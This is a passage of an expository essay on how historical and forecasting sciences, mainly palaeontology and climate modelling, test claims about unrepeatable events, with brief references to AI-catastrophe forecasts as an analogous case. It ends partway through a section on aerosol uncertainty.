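# How sciences of unrepeatable events test their claims, and what carries over to AI risk

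## How evidence can bear on an event no one can repeat

Several sciences study events that nobody can observe directly or repeat. Climate scientists estimate how warm the Earth will be in 2100, palaeontologists explain why the dinosaurs died out about 65 million years ago, and cosmologists describe the history of the universe. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now make claims of this kind too, for example that future AI systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. "Projective science" is a working label, not an established name, for any science that makes testable claims about such events.

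An experimenter who doubts a laboratory result repeats it, then changes one condition at a time until the cause is clear. Nobody can do that with the year 2100. What people can test is the claim's consequences for things within reach. If a large asteroid struck the Earth at the end of the Cretaceous period, rocks of that age should contain debris from it, and a geologist can go and look. The consequences that scientists check are mainly of these kinds:

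- later outcomes: someone publishes a claim, waits, and compares it with what happened;
- the known past: a model meant for the future should also reproduce what has already happened;
- patterns: two causes with the same total effect may spread it differently over space, height or time, and the pattern that one particular cause would produce is its fingerprint;
- traces: physical remnants of a past event, such as a crater or a fossil, survive for people to study;
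- independent lines of evidence: methods that could have disagreed lead to one conclusion, which scientists call consilience;
- small-scale cases: an experiment or a minor event stands in for the large one, and people then have to ask whether the result holds at full size.

Writers often confuse four terms. A forecast is a claim about an outcome, published before anyone knows the outcome. A projection is a forecast conditional on assumed inputs. A climate projection, for example, estimates the warming that would follow from an assumed path of emissions, so it can miss because the physics was wrong or because the world emitted a different amount. In a hindcast, modellers run a model over a past period and compare the output with what happened. An out-of-sample test compares a claim or model with data that played no part in building or adjusting it. A forecast is always tested out of sample,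 because the data did not exist when its author published it. A hindcast often is not, because the modellers knew the outcome and may have adjusted uncertain parameters until the output matched it, a practice called tuning.

### How much a result counts for

A claim can have a consequence that turns out true and still gain nothing from it. The standard tool for seeing why is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if a rival is true. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, take the underlying principle from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who called it the Law of Likelihood. For an observation $O$ and hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$, the degree to which $O$ favours $H_1$ is

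$$\frac{\Pr(O|H_1)}{\Pr(O|H_2)}$$

Sober and Steel give the example of a process with two possible states, 0 and 1. An observer finds it in state 0 today and wants to know which state it was in long ago. Today's observation has a probability of 0.96 if the past state was 0, and 0.02 if it was 1. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.96/0.02 = 48, so Sober and Steel count the observation as strong evidence that the past state was 0.

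The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, but a conclusion also requires the prior odds, meaning the odds before the evidence came in. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Suppose the observer had thought state 1 four times as probable as state 0, so the prior odds for state 0 were one to four. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 48 gives posterior odds of twelve to one, or a probability of about 92%. A colleague whose prior odds were one to 480 would end at one to ten, or about 9%. Both updated correctly on the same evidence, yet they still disagree. This is common with claims about rare catastrophes, where people's prior odds differ widely.

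If the observation has a probability of 0.96 under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however striking the observation or however confidently someone predicted it. Suppose a person argues that AI will cause a catastrophe and cites the rapid rise in AI systems' scores on tests of mathematics and programming. An opponent who thinks that AI will become very capable and remain safe would have given that rise the same probability, so the rise doesn't favor either view. It does count against the view that progress would stall. The weight of a result therefore depends on how probable each rival hypothesis made it.

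If a hypothesis is too vague to give any observation a definite probability, it has no likelihood ratio, and nothing can count for or against it. Multiplying the ratios from several pieces of evidence is valid only if the pieces are independent under each hypothesis, a condition that fails if they share a source of error.

### Cleland's case for historical science

Henry Gee, an editor of the journal *Nature*, argued that hypotheses about the remote past are unscientific because no experiment can test them. The philosopher Carol Cleland gave the best-known answer in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (2001). She begins with the standard Gee applied, associated with Karl Popper, under which a scientist derives a risky prediction from a hypothesis and rejects the hypothesis if the prediction fails. But every prediction also rests on auxiliary assumptions,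 such as those about instruments and background conditions, so a failure shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied, astronomers kept the theory, dropped the assumption that no planet lay beyond Uranus, and found Neptune. Cleland argues that experimenters spend most of their time guarding against false positives and false negatives by varying the conditions around a test.

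That safeguard depends on being able to run the next experiment. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, illustrates this with the Viking landers, which tested Martian soil for microbes in 1976. As expected if microbes were present, the soil gave off radioactive carbon dioxide when it received a labelled nutrient, and the reaction stopped after three hours of heating at 160°C. But a second dose of nutrient several days later did not set off the new burst of activity that microbes should have produced. Nobody had planned for that result, and nobody could send up a further control, which left the investigators in much the same position as historians. Most scientists came to favour a chemical explanation, while two of the original investigators continued to insist that they had found life.

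Cleland argues that historical scientists use a different pattern of reasoning that can be just as sound. They collect puzzling traces, propose several competing explanations, and look for a "smoking gun", which she defines as a trace or set of traces showing that one available hypothesis is a better causal explanation of the evidence than its rivals.

Cleland's main case is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Before 1980 the candidate explanations included disease, climate change, volcanism and an asteroid impact. Luis and Walter Alvarez then measured the metal iridium in the thin clay layer that marks the end of the Cretaceous and found about ten parts per billion, against a background of about 0.3. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust but more common in the mantle and in asteroids. The discovery therefore had a high likelihood ratio for impact against disease, but a ratio much nearer 1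 for impact against volcanism. Quartz in the layer favoured impact over volcanism, because it had a pattern of fractures that geologists knew only from impact craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Cleland does not calculate ratios herself, though she suspects that one could restate her account in terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the odds calculation.

Cleland argues that we can expect a smoking gun to exist because of what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. Most events leave many more traces than an investigator needs. When a baseball breaks a window, glass scatters everywhere, and a few shards are enough to infer what happened. A criminal who wants to hide a shooting has to remove every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin, whereas one decision would have prevented the shooting. Cleland allows that the traces may make their cause only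 highly probable, not certain, but she thinks the argument still holds.

A smoking gun is weaker evidence if scientists may have missed a rival explanation. The Martian meteorite ALH84001, found in Antarctica in 1984, contains tiny magnetite crystals just like those some terrestrial bacteria make. When Cleland wrote, no known non-biological process produced crystals of that shape and purity. A NASA team called them a smoking gun for Martian life, but most scientists did not agree, partly because an unknown chemical process might make them and partly because years of work on the rock had found no second trace as hard to explain without life. The asteroid hypothesis did have a second trace, the shocked quartz, which was hard to explain without an impact.

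### Turner's reply: some traces are gone

The philosopher Derek Turner objected in 2005 that the processes that preserve evidence of the past also destroy it. *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (Turner 2015) restates the argument, which concerns what he calls local underdetermination. This occurs when two incompatible hypotheses are genuine rivals, the available evidence supports them equally, neither is clearly simpler or more explanatory, and background theory gives some reason to think that no future evidence will decide between them. The argument depends mainly on the last condition. In Elliott Sober's example, a ball released from anywhere on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its final position gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two starting points. If fossilisation erases differences between possible pasts in the same way, researchers cannot recover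 them through ingenuity.

Turner cites a result of Sober and Steel that information about the past decays exponentially in processes where each state depends only on the one before and any state can eventually lead to any other. Biologists have to find out case by case whether a given evolutionary process meets those conditions.

Turner's own example was a prediction that probably nobody would ever know the colours of the dinosaurs. In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues showed that fossil feathers can preserve melanosomes, the microscopic pigment bodies whose shape indicates colour in living birds. Two years later another team inferred that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Turner concedes that his prediction failed but denies that this settles the wider dispute. One success does not show that fossils can answer most questions that look unanswerable,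 and each answer tends to raise finer questions, such as the colour of the hatchlings. Some predictions like Turner's still look safe. The fossil record almost certainly does not contain the number of tyrannosaurs alive just before the asteroid struck, because so small a share of any species fossilises.

His most useful distinction is between betting that present methods will not answer a question and betting that no method ever will. Nobody has worked out dinosaur colours with the methods of 2005, so the first bet would have been right, but he made the second bet and lost.

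Cleland (2011), in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, grants that traces degrade and sometimes vanish, and that the true explanation may never occur to anyone. But she maintains that the asymmetry is a well-supported physical fact, which makes it reasonable to keep looking. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, accepts that much geological practice fits her description, but he points to important research that involves no search for a smoking gun and disputes the small role she gives to prediction. By 2015 he regarded the remaining difference as one of emphasis, which seems right. Cleland's argument defeats Gee's blanket charge, but we can't use it to determine in advance whether a particular question about the past has an answer.

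The same asymmetry makes prediction harder. Cleland (2012), in *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, observes that the present holds records of the past but none of the future. Geologists can confidently infer that an enormous eruption occurred at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago, yet they have great difficulty predicting the next eruption of Vesuvius, because it depends on too many conditions, some of them unknown. She says the study of climate change faces the same difficulty. Her defence therefore supports claims about how the dinosaurs died, but not claims about 2100 or about an AI catastrophe that has not happened. Those claims have to rest on models and on the other kinds of evidence.

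### Weather-like and climate-like problems

How much to trust a forecasting model depends on how often its forecasts could be checked against outcomes. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, divide forecasting problems on this basis. In a weather-like problem, the same system makes forecasts repeatedly, and the outcomes arrive soon enough to score them. A weather model that issues a forecast every six hours for five years produces about 7,300 of them, so its users can learn in which seasons and at what range it fails. In a climate-like problem, there may be only one forecast, or the outcome may be so far off that modellers will have replaced the model long before it arrives. One of their examples is physicists' calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the Earth's atmosphere.

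A model's good record at short range does not by itself show that its long-range forecasts are reliable. Thompson and Smith report that a weather model run forward to this date next year gives less information than a table of past temperatures for the time of year. One reason is the butterfly effect, in which small errors in the starting conditions grow. Forecasters handle it by running the model many times from slightly different starts, but this assumes the equations are right. If the equations are slightly wrong, even a perfect starting point eventually leads to badly misleading probabilities. Thompson and Smith call this the "Hawkmoth Effect".

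Equations can also leave something out altogether. Cleland cites early simulations of a "snowball Earth", a planet frozen from pole to pole, in which the freeze could never end. The modellers had omitted volcanoes, which would keep venting carbon dioxide until the greenhouse effect melted the ice. Thompson and Smith call an event that a model cannot produce a "Big Surprise", and running the model more times won't reveal its probability.

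For weather-like problems, Thompson and Smith advise continuing to test the model out of sample. For climate-like problems, they recommend expert judgement that is informed by how well the model reproduces the past and explicit about its known faults. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, did this in 2013. Its climate models gave a 90% range for global temperature in 2100, but the panel judged that the real temperature had only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside it. That raises the probability of an outcome outside the range from 10% to roughly 33%. This large correction rests on the judgement of people who had worked on the models, and no one can check it until 2100. Thompson and Smith reply that quoting the 90% unaltered would also be a judgement, that the model's structure is perfect.

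A forecast of catastrophe from AI is climate-like, because there is no archive of earlier cases to score it against and the systems involved would differ from those that anyone has studied. But many climate-like claims contain parts that people can score sooner. A projection for 2100 also implies something about 2000 and 2020, and climate modellers have been publishing projections since the 1970s, so the early ones can now be compared with what happened.

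## Climate projections scored against what happened next

In 2019 Hausfather, Drake and colleagues published *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, the first systematic comparison of these early projections, which go back to 1970, with later temperatures. They searched papers from before the early 1990s for projections that gave both a series of future temperatures and the carbon dioxide concentrations behind it, and found 14 in 11 papers. They added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the last of which was published in 2001.

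They scored each of these 17 projections against five records of global surface temperature, from its year of publication to the end of 2017, or to the end of the model run if that came sooner. They left a projection from the IPCC's 2007 report out of the main analysis because ten years was too short to tell a warming trend from natural ups and downs.

All of these were out-of-sample tests. A forecaster in the early 1970s could not have succeeded by extending the recent trend, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for some decades.

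Hausfather and colleagues called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 projections met this test for warming over time. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little.

### Separating the physics from the emissions

Climate scientists express emissions and other influences from outside the climate system as a forcing, the change they cause in the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. In eight of the 17 projections, the assumed forcing grew significantly faster or slower than in the best later estimates.

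To remove this error, Hausfather and colleagues compared how much each model warmed per unit of forcing with how much the real world did. They expressed the result as an implied transient climate response, roughly the warming to expect by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, before the oceans have fully caught up:

$$\text{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F_{\text{anthro}}}$$

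Here $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre, $\Delta T$ is the change in temperature, and $\Delta F_{\text{anthro}}$ is the change in forcing from human activity. Suppose the world warms by 0.2°C per decade while forcing grows by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade. The implied response is 3.7 × 0.2/0.4, or 1.85°C. A model that assumed forcing growth of 0.6 and warmed by 0.3°C per decade would have overestimated the warming by half, but its implied response would also be 1.85°C, so the error would have come from its assumed emissions rather than its physics.

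On this measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of a forecast of no change at all:

$$S = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{projection}}}{E_{\text{no change}}}$$

$E$ is the root-mean-square error in the trend. A perfect projection scores 1, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below 0. The average score was 0.69 for both warming over time and warming per unit of forcing.

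The correction raised the number of passes from 10 to 14 without raising the average skill. Eight projections scored higher after it, eight scored lower and one stayed the same. This is partly because estimates of past forcing are uncertain, which widens the margins and makes the test easier to pass. Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection passed on warming per unit of forcing with a median score of 0.51, but its uncertainty range ran from −0.11 to 0.94, so the pass means only that the data can't rule the model out.

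A forecast of no change is also an easy baseline to beat once the world is visibly warming. It was a serious alternative in 1970, but by 2001 a forecaster could probably have beaten it by extending the trend of the previous two decades, so the early projections are more impressive. The 17 projections are not 17 independent tests, because several share a model or method and all are scored against the same few decades of warming.

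### Hansen's 1988 projection

The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and his colleagues published in 1988, the year he testified about it to the US Congress. They ran one model under three sets of assumptions. Emissions grew rapidly in Scenario A and were cut drastically in Scenario C. The team called Scenario B, which lay between them, "perhaps the most plausible of the three."

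Scenario B overestimated the warming from 1988 to 2017 by about 54%. Its skill score on warming over time was 0.48, which roughly corresponds to an error a little over half that of a no-change forecast.

Forcing grew 27% faster in Scenario B than in reality, mostly because Hansen's team expected more methane and more halocarbons, industrial gases that include those used in old refrigerators. The scenario's carbon dioxide was close to the actual level. Dividing the warming ratio, 1.54, by the forcing ratio, 1.27, gives about 1.21, so the model warmed roughly 21% too much per unit of forcing. That fits the second skill score, 0.79, and is within the uncertainty of the observations. Some of the 21% arises because the model trends use air temperature everywhere, whereas the observational records use water temperature over the oceans, which makes model trends look about 7% too high.

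Incorrect emissions assumptions therefore account for a little more than half of the overshoot in Scenario B. The model probably also overestimated warming somewhat, but not by enough to show clearly in the data.

Roger Pielke Jr., a science-policy researcher, didn't accept that this cleared the projection. He commented on Gavin Schmidt's (2019) *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, a summary of the study on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, that the study confirmed what had long been obvious, that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". (Schmidt works at the same NASA institute and is a co-author of the study.) Pielke agreed that nobody should fault Hansen for failing to foresee energy use or policy. He thought evaluators should pick the scenario whose inputs came closest to reality and then judge its temperatures. He thought either A or B would do, since both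 had carbon dioxide about right and the other gases mattered much less.

The disagreement is about that last step. If the other gases contributed little, Scenario B was a fair test and the model failed it. The forcing estimates do not support Pielke on this, because errors in those gases were the main reason Scenario B's total forcing grew 27% too fast and Scenario A's 97% too fast. Pielke also repeated his 2008 comment that observed temperatures lay outside the range of all three scenarios, but the observed warming trend is now within that range. According to RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, the world has warmed by 0.23°C per decade since 1984, against 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15 in Scenarios A, B and C. On those figures Scenario B warmed about 26% too fast, not 54%, but the two percentages cover different periods, and the newer one includes the very warm years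 after 2017.

### When the correction is fair

It seems fair to judge the physics separately from the emissions, because a projection is a conditional claim. Hansen's team claimed that if forcing followed a certain path, temperature would follow a corresponding one. They had no special knowledge of how much methane the world would emit, and international policy could change that amount.

The same reasoning could excuse almost any failure. A modeller can always blame a missed projection on its inputs, and one who publishes three scenarios is likely to come close with at least one. Estimates of past forcing are also uncertain, mainly because nobody knows exactly how much sunlight aerosols (fine particles from pollution and other sources) have reflected. A modeller who chooses among those estimates afterwards could pick the one that makes the model look accurate.

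Hausfather and colleagues had less room to do this. The original modellers had published their carbon dioxide assumptions alongside their temperature projections, so nobody could invent those assumptions later. Hausfather's team took 1,000 estimates of the observed forcing from another team and applied the same correction to every model, including those it made look worse. S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider's 1971 projection still failed, showing too little warming both before and after the correction. Schneider found in 1975 that the calculation had left out part of the physics of the stratosphere and some of the sunlight that water vapour absorbs, and he published a much better projection with Starley Thompson in 1981.

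The method also has a known weakness when a model's assumed forcing levels off. The oceans take time to warm, so the model's temperature can keep rising after its forcing has stopped increasing, and dividing one by the other then gives too high a response. Hansen's Scenario C held forcing roughly constant after 2000, and its skill fell from 0.66 to 0.28 after the correction, while the scores of Scenarios A and B, from the same model, rose to about 0.8. Hausfather and colleagues take this as a limit of the method when assumed forcing departs dramatically from reality. That is plausible, though a critic could fairly ask whether they would have looked as hard for a flaw in the method if the score had risen.

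Even a fair correction doesn't make a poor forecast useful to someone who needed to know the temperature. A planner in 1988 who took Scenario B as the likely future would have prepared for one and a half times the warming that occurred over the next three decades.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Some early projections got the temperature right because two errors cancelled. The clearest case is J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, which scored 0.91 on warming over time, among the best of the 17, but 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing. His model warmed too much per unit of forcing, but its forcing was too low because it left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

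Other models of the 1970s had milder versions of the same two errors. They projected warming that was too fast because the atmosphere in them adjusted to extra forcing at once, with no allowance for the heat that the deep ocean absorbs. They also left out gases other than carbon dioxide, which slowed the projected warming. Most used carbon dioxide projections that were too high, which offset part of this omission.

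The table gives the median scores for some of the projections.

| Projection | Scored over | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mitchell 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | 1981–2017 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
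| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC first report 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The accuracy of Mitchell's temperatures was not by itself a good reason to trust the model, because it depended on errors that cancelled out and might not have kept cancelling as emissions changed. J. S. Sawyer's 1972 projection scored 0.83 on both measures, but Schmidt calls even that success "somewhat fortuitous".

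### The Pinatubo forecast

The long projections all concern a slow rise in temperature, which many different models could produce. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 gave Hansen's group a chance at a sharper test. It put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where the gas formed a haze that reflected sunlight. The group ran its climate model with an estimate of the haze and published a forecast in early 1992. It predicted that global cooling would begin in late 1991 and peak in late 1992 at about half a degree Celsius, and that record warmth would return later in the decade.

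Global temperature fell in 1992 by roughly the forecast amount, and by 1998 it had passed its old record. The forecast went against the trend of the time, gave a size and a date, and could be checked within months. Someone who doubted that the model handled forcing correctly would have given this sequence of cooling and recovery a low probability, so the likelihood ratio is a good deal higher than for a forecast that "it will get warmer".

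Pinatubo tests the climate's fast response, because the haze cleared within a few years, before the deep ocean could adjust. It is therefore a weaker test of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It complements the 17 projections because Hausfather and colleagues left volcanic forcing out of their calculation. They did so because temperature doesn't respond to sudden and gradual changes in forcing in the same proportion.

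### Comparisons through 2025

Newer projections come mostly from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. Every year, RealClimate compares three generations of these models with observations, and it judges that the long-term trends in the second generation, CMIP5 (from about 2011), fit actual temperatures well.

The latest generation of models, CMIP6, is harder to score because its modellers used observed greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other inputs up to 2014 and assumed values only after that. A CMIP6 trend that starts in 1979 is mostly a hindcast, so its agreement with observations is weaker evidence than that of a projection made in 1975.

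Some CMIP6 models also have a climate sensitivity that most researchers consider too high. Schmidt (2024), in *Spencer's Shenanigans*, gives surface warming trends from 1980 with and without these models. The observed trend was 0.20°C per decade. The full set of models averaged 0.26 (95% range 0.16 to 0.46), while the models whose transient response falls within the IPCC's likely range averaged 0.23 (range 0.16 to 0.31).

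Roy Spencer, a climate scientist at the University of Alabama in Huntsville who has long argued that models exaggerate warming, interprets similar numbers differently. In *Spencer vs. Schmidt* (2024), he says the models warmed about 40% too fast on average over the past half-century, or 28% too fast from 1979 to 2022 after he removed the models with the most extreme climate sensitivities. Adding 2023, a record-warm year, reduced the 28% to 24%. *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025* (Spencer, 2026) ranks the observed trend among those of 34 models and reports that it has moved up one place since his last ranking, mainly because 2024 was so warm.

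Neither set of figures is wrong. Spencer compares reality with the model average. Schmidt objects that averaging smooths out natural swings such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, because their timing differs from run to run. The real climate, like a single run, still has those swings, so he thinks the right test is whether the observed trend could have come from one run of the model.

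Schmidt has the better statistical argument, but his test gets easier to pass as the models disagree more. With a range of 0.16 to 0.46, the highest warming rate that passes is nearly three times the lowest. Removing the most sensitive models narrows the range, but Schmidt names the historical record as one of the lines of evidence on sensitivity, so the improved fit may come partly from selecting models with the same record used to test them. Spencer's weaker claim, that observed surface warming lies towards the low end of the models, is hard to dispute. Schmidt grants it for surface air temperature but replies that sea surface temperatures lie nearer the high end.

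### Where models succeed and fail

Errors in different regions can offset each other in the global average temperature. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature on 27 features of the climate and sorts them by how well models reproduce the observed trends. Most of these comparisons are hindcasts too.

| Verdict | Number | Meaning | Examples |
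| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 10 | Direction and size of the trend right in most models | Global temperature, total water vapour in the air, marine heatwaves |
| Partial success | 7 | Direction right, size wrong or in doubt | Warming of the tropical troposphere, Arctic sea ice, the growing imbalance between energy entering and leaving the Earth |
| Discrepancy | 6 | Models and observations disagree | Tropical Pacific pattern, Southern Ocean temperature, humidity in dry regions |
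| Uncertain | 4 | Poor data, large natural variability or possibly the right answer for the wrong reason | Southern storm tracks, winter temperatures in central Eurasia |

The most prominent failure is in the tropical Pacific. Most models simulate more warming in the east than in the west over recent decades, which would have weakened the temperature contrast between them. Instead, the east cooled relative to the west and the contrast grew. Simpson and colleagues checked 495 simulations for the years 1979 to 2023 and found only one with a trend as large as the central observed estimate. Only 20 reached even the low end of the observational uncertainty range.

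This error affects how to interpret the models' success on global temperature, because simulations with more warming in the eastern Pacific also tend to warm more globally. Simpson and colleagues think that excess warming there probably contributes to excess global warming in the models. Yet the real world has warmed more than the models would predict given its eastern Pacific temperatures. One plausible reading is that the models get global warming roughly right while getting some of its parts wrong, as Mitchell did in 1970. Arctic sea ice supports the same reading. In one study of CMIP5 models, the only simulations that lost ice as fast as the real Arctic were those that warmed the planet too much.

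Some apparent model failures turned out to be faults in the data. Earlier researchers had reported that winter cold extremes in the Northern Hemisphere were increasing, contrary to the models. Later researchers found that the increase came from changes in where measurements were taken. With consistent coverage, both models and observations showed a decline. Simpson and colleagues also warn that discrepancies are probably easier to publish than successes, and that people who test enough variables, regions and periods will find some mismatches by chance.

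Spencer's choice of the US Corn Belt is an example of the last problem. He pointed out that summers there have warmed less than in the models, and defended the choice by the region's importance to the world's food supply. Schmidt (2026), in the second part of *Spencer's Shenanigans*, repeated the comparison and found that all but two of 144 simulations warmed more than the observed 0.1°C per decade. But the 95% range on the observed trend ran from −0.07 to 0.27°C per decade, and the Corn Belt had almost the lowest summer trend of all the US regions in the dataset. When he tried the Northwest, the observations agreed much better with the models. The Corn Belt mismatch is still useful for forecasting maize harvests, but not as a test of the models as a whole.

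### The dispute over the troposphere

Spencer's stronger evidence comes from above the surface, in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Models project the strongest warming in its upper part over the tropics. Spencer and his colleague John Christy produce UAH, one of the main satellite records of tropospheric temperature. *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026* (Spencer, 2026) reports a global lower-troposphere trend of 0.16°C per decade from January 1979 to May 2026.

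*Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* (Spencer, 2026) compares 39 climate models with separate averages of three satellite datasets, three weather-balloon datasets and two reanalyses, which combine many kinds of measurement in a weather model. All 39 models showed faster warming than all three averages. Spencer suspects that the models overstate water vapour feedback, in which warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

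In his 2024 reply about the global lower troposphere, Schmidt first criticized how Spencer presented the data. Spencer draws the model average without the spread and lines up the trends to meet in 1979, which puts the whole visual gap at the recent end. Spencer answers, correctly, that the alignment doesn't change the trends, and argues that they should be compared from a common starting point. Schmidt's trends for the three satellite datasets were 0.21, 0.14 and 0.14°C per decade. The models averaged 0.29, with a 95% range of 0.20 to 0.46. Leaving out models with an implausible response lowered the average only to 0.27, with a range of 0.20 to 0.34.

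Schmidt concedes that the gap between models and observations is larger than at the surface, though far smaller than Spencer implies. By the test Schmidt recommends, two of the three satellite trends fall below the models' range and the third is only just inside it. The models do not match the satellite data well, even when the graph is drawn differently.

It is less clear what the gap means for the rest of the physics. Simpson and colleagues class the tropical troposphere as a partial success, because the models correctly projected warming but projected too much of it. They think the excess probably comes from a combination of natural variability that held back the real warming, errors in the forcing that modellers supplied, overly sensitive models and remaining faults in the measurements. A recent revision removed much of the warming from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's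 dataset, which had once shown the most. The revision moved the observations further from the models and showed how much these records depend on how their makers process the raw data.

If natural variability has slowed warming in the tropics, the gap should narrow when the Pacific shifts to its opposite phase. If the models' water vapour feedback is too strong, as Spencer believes, the gap should keep growing as the planet warms.

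## Reproducing the known past: hindcasts, tuning and ancient climates

It may take decades to see whether that gap closes or grows. In the meantime, modellers test their models mainly against the past. Most models reproduce the rise in global temperature since the nineteenth century well, but how much this counts in the models' favour depends on how far modellers adjusted them to fit that record.

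### How modellers run the past

A complex climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes roughly 100 km across, stacked in about 50 layers. It calculates how air, heat and moisture move between the boxes for every 10 to 30 minutes of simulated time. Many clouds are smaller than a box, so modellers replace them with formulas that estimate their effect from the average conditions inside it. These formulas rest partly on physics and partly on observations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* explains. When modellers tune a model, they usually adjust the numbers in these formulas that nobody knows precisely.

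To simulate the past, modellers first hold greenhouse gases and other outside influences at their 1850 levels and run the model until the atmosphere and oceans come into balance. This takes hundreds to thousands of simulated years, or weeks to months of computing. They then start the historical run in 1850 and feed in estimates of how greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanic eruptions, sunlight, ozone and land use changed over time, but they don't feed in the observed temperatures.

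The starting state resembles the climate of 1850 but not its actual weather, so modellers repeat the run many times from different starting states. The average of the runs shows the response to forcing, and the spread shows how far natural variability can move temperature above or below that average.

Some tuning is unavoidable, because an untuned model would drift from the Earth's actual climate. Modellers mostly tune to keep the global temperature stable at a realistic level. Tuning towards the recorded warming is more controversial. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) cites a survey of 23 modelling centres in which 35% called twentieth-century warming an important target and 30% said they would not consider it at all. A post on RealClimate (2016) disputed a magazine's claim that nearly every model had been calibrated precisely to the record. The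 CMIP5 models produced between 0.25 and 1.17°C of warming for the twentieth century, which is too wide a range for precise tuning.

### A model tuned to match the record

Mauritsen and Roeckner describe a case in which the developers did tune to the record, and did so openly. The previous climate model of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology had a climate sensitivity of about 3.5°C and had already warmed more than the real world. In 2013 the developers corrected programming errors that affected clouds and the conservation of energy, and the sensitivity doubled to about 7°C. In the corrected model, low tropical clouds disappeared quickly as the planet warmed, which caused further warming because those clouds reflect sunlight.

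The developers wanted to keep the corrections and had no plans to add the extra aerosol cooling that could have offset some of the warming. They decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3°C. They based that number on their collective experience as of 2014, without calculating what the record implied.

The standard way to measure sensitivity was too slow for trial and error, so they used a shortcut. They ran only the atmosphere for ten years, once with ordinary sea surface temperatures and once with the sea 4°C warmer, and measured how much more energy the planet lost to space per degree of warming. Calling that quantity $\lambda$, they estimated

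$$\text{sensitivity}_{\text{new}} \approx \text{sensitivity}_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\lambda_{\text{old}}}{\lambda_{\text{new}}}$$

The two runs took one night. If the new model sheds half as much extra energy per degree of warming as the old one, it has to warm about twice as much to get back into balance.

The most effective adjustment was to make small, shallow clouds mix faster with the air around them. This left more moisture at the heights where clouds could form, so the model lost less cloud as it warmed. Two other adjustments that lowered the sensitivity also thinned the Arctic sea ice or reduced rain on tropical land. At one stage the sensitivity rose back to 4.8°C, but it ended at about 2.8°C. In 100 historical runs with one version of the model and ten with the next, MPI-ESM1.2, the average warming closely followed the observed record.

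That match is weak evidence that the sensitivity is right. The developers chose the sensitivity to bring the warming close to the record, and would presumably have kept adjusting if it had not. A good match was therefore likely whether the Earth's true sensitivity is 2.8°C or something else, which puts the likelihood ratio near 1. The match still has some value, because the developers aimed at one number and did not fit the model decade by decade, so the timing of the warming could have come out wrong.

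The RealClimate post judged that avoiding a sensitivity of 7°C was probably justified, since plenty of other evidence rules it out, but that tuning to a specific value within the accepted range was not. Mauritsen and Roeckner respond to this kind of worry by saying that they were trying to match the recorded warming and adjusted the sensitivity only as a means to that. That is a fair account of their motives, but MPI-ESM1.2's sensitivity still partly reflects its developers' earlier opinion, so the model is not fully independent evidence for a value near 3°C.

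Other centres may have done something similar without reporting it. Mauritsen and Roeckner argue that ordinary model development should occasionally produce a very sensitive model by chance, yet the two generations before CMIP6 contained none as sensitive as theirs had briefly been. One possible reason is that developers discarded such models, though Mauritsen and Roeckner can't say how often this happened.

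### One past, two futures

Even a model that nobody tuned to the record could match it for the wrong reason, because aerosols have offset an uncertain amount of the warming from greenhouse gases. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), a proposed set of standard tests for climate models, gives the IPCC's very likely range for aerosol forcing as −2.0 to −0.5 watts per square metre.

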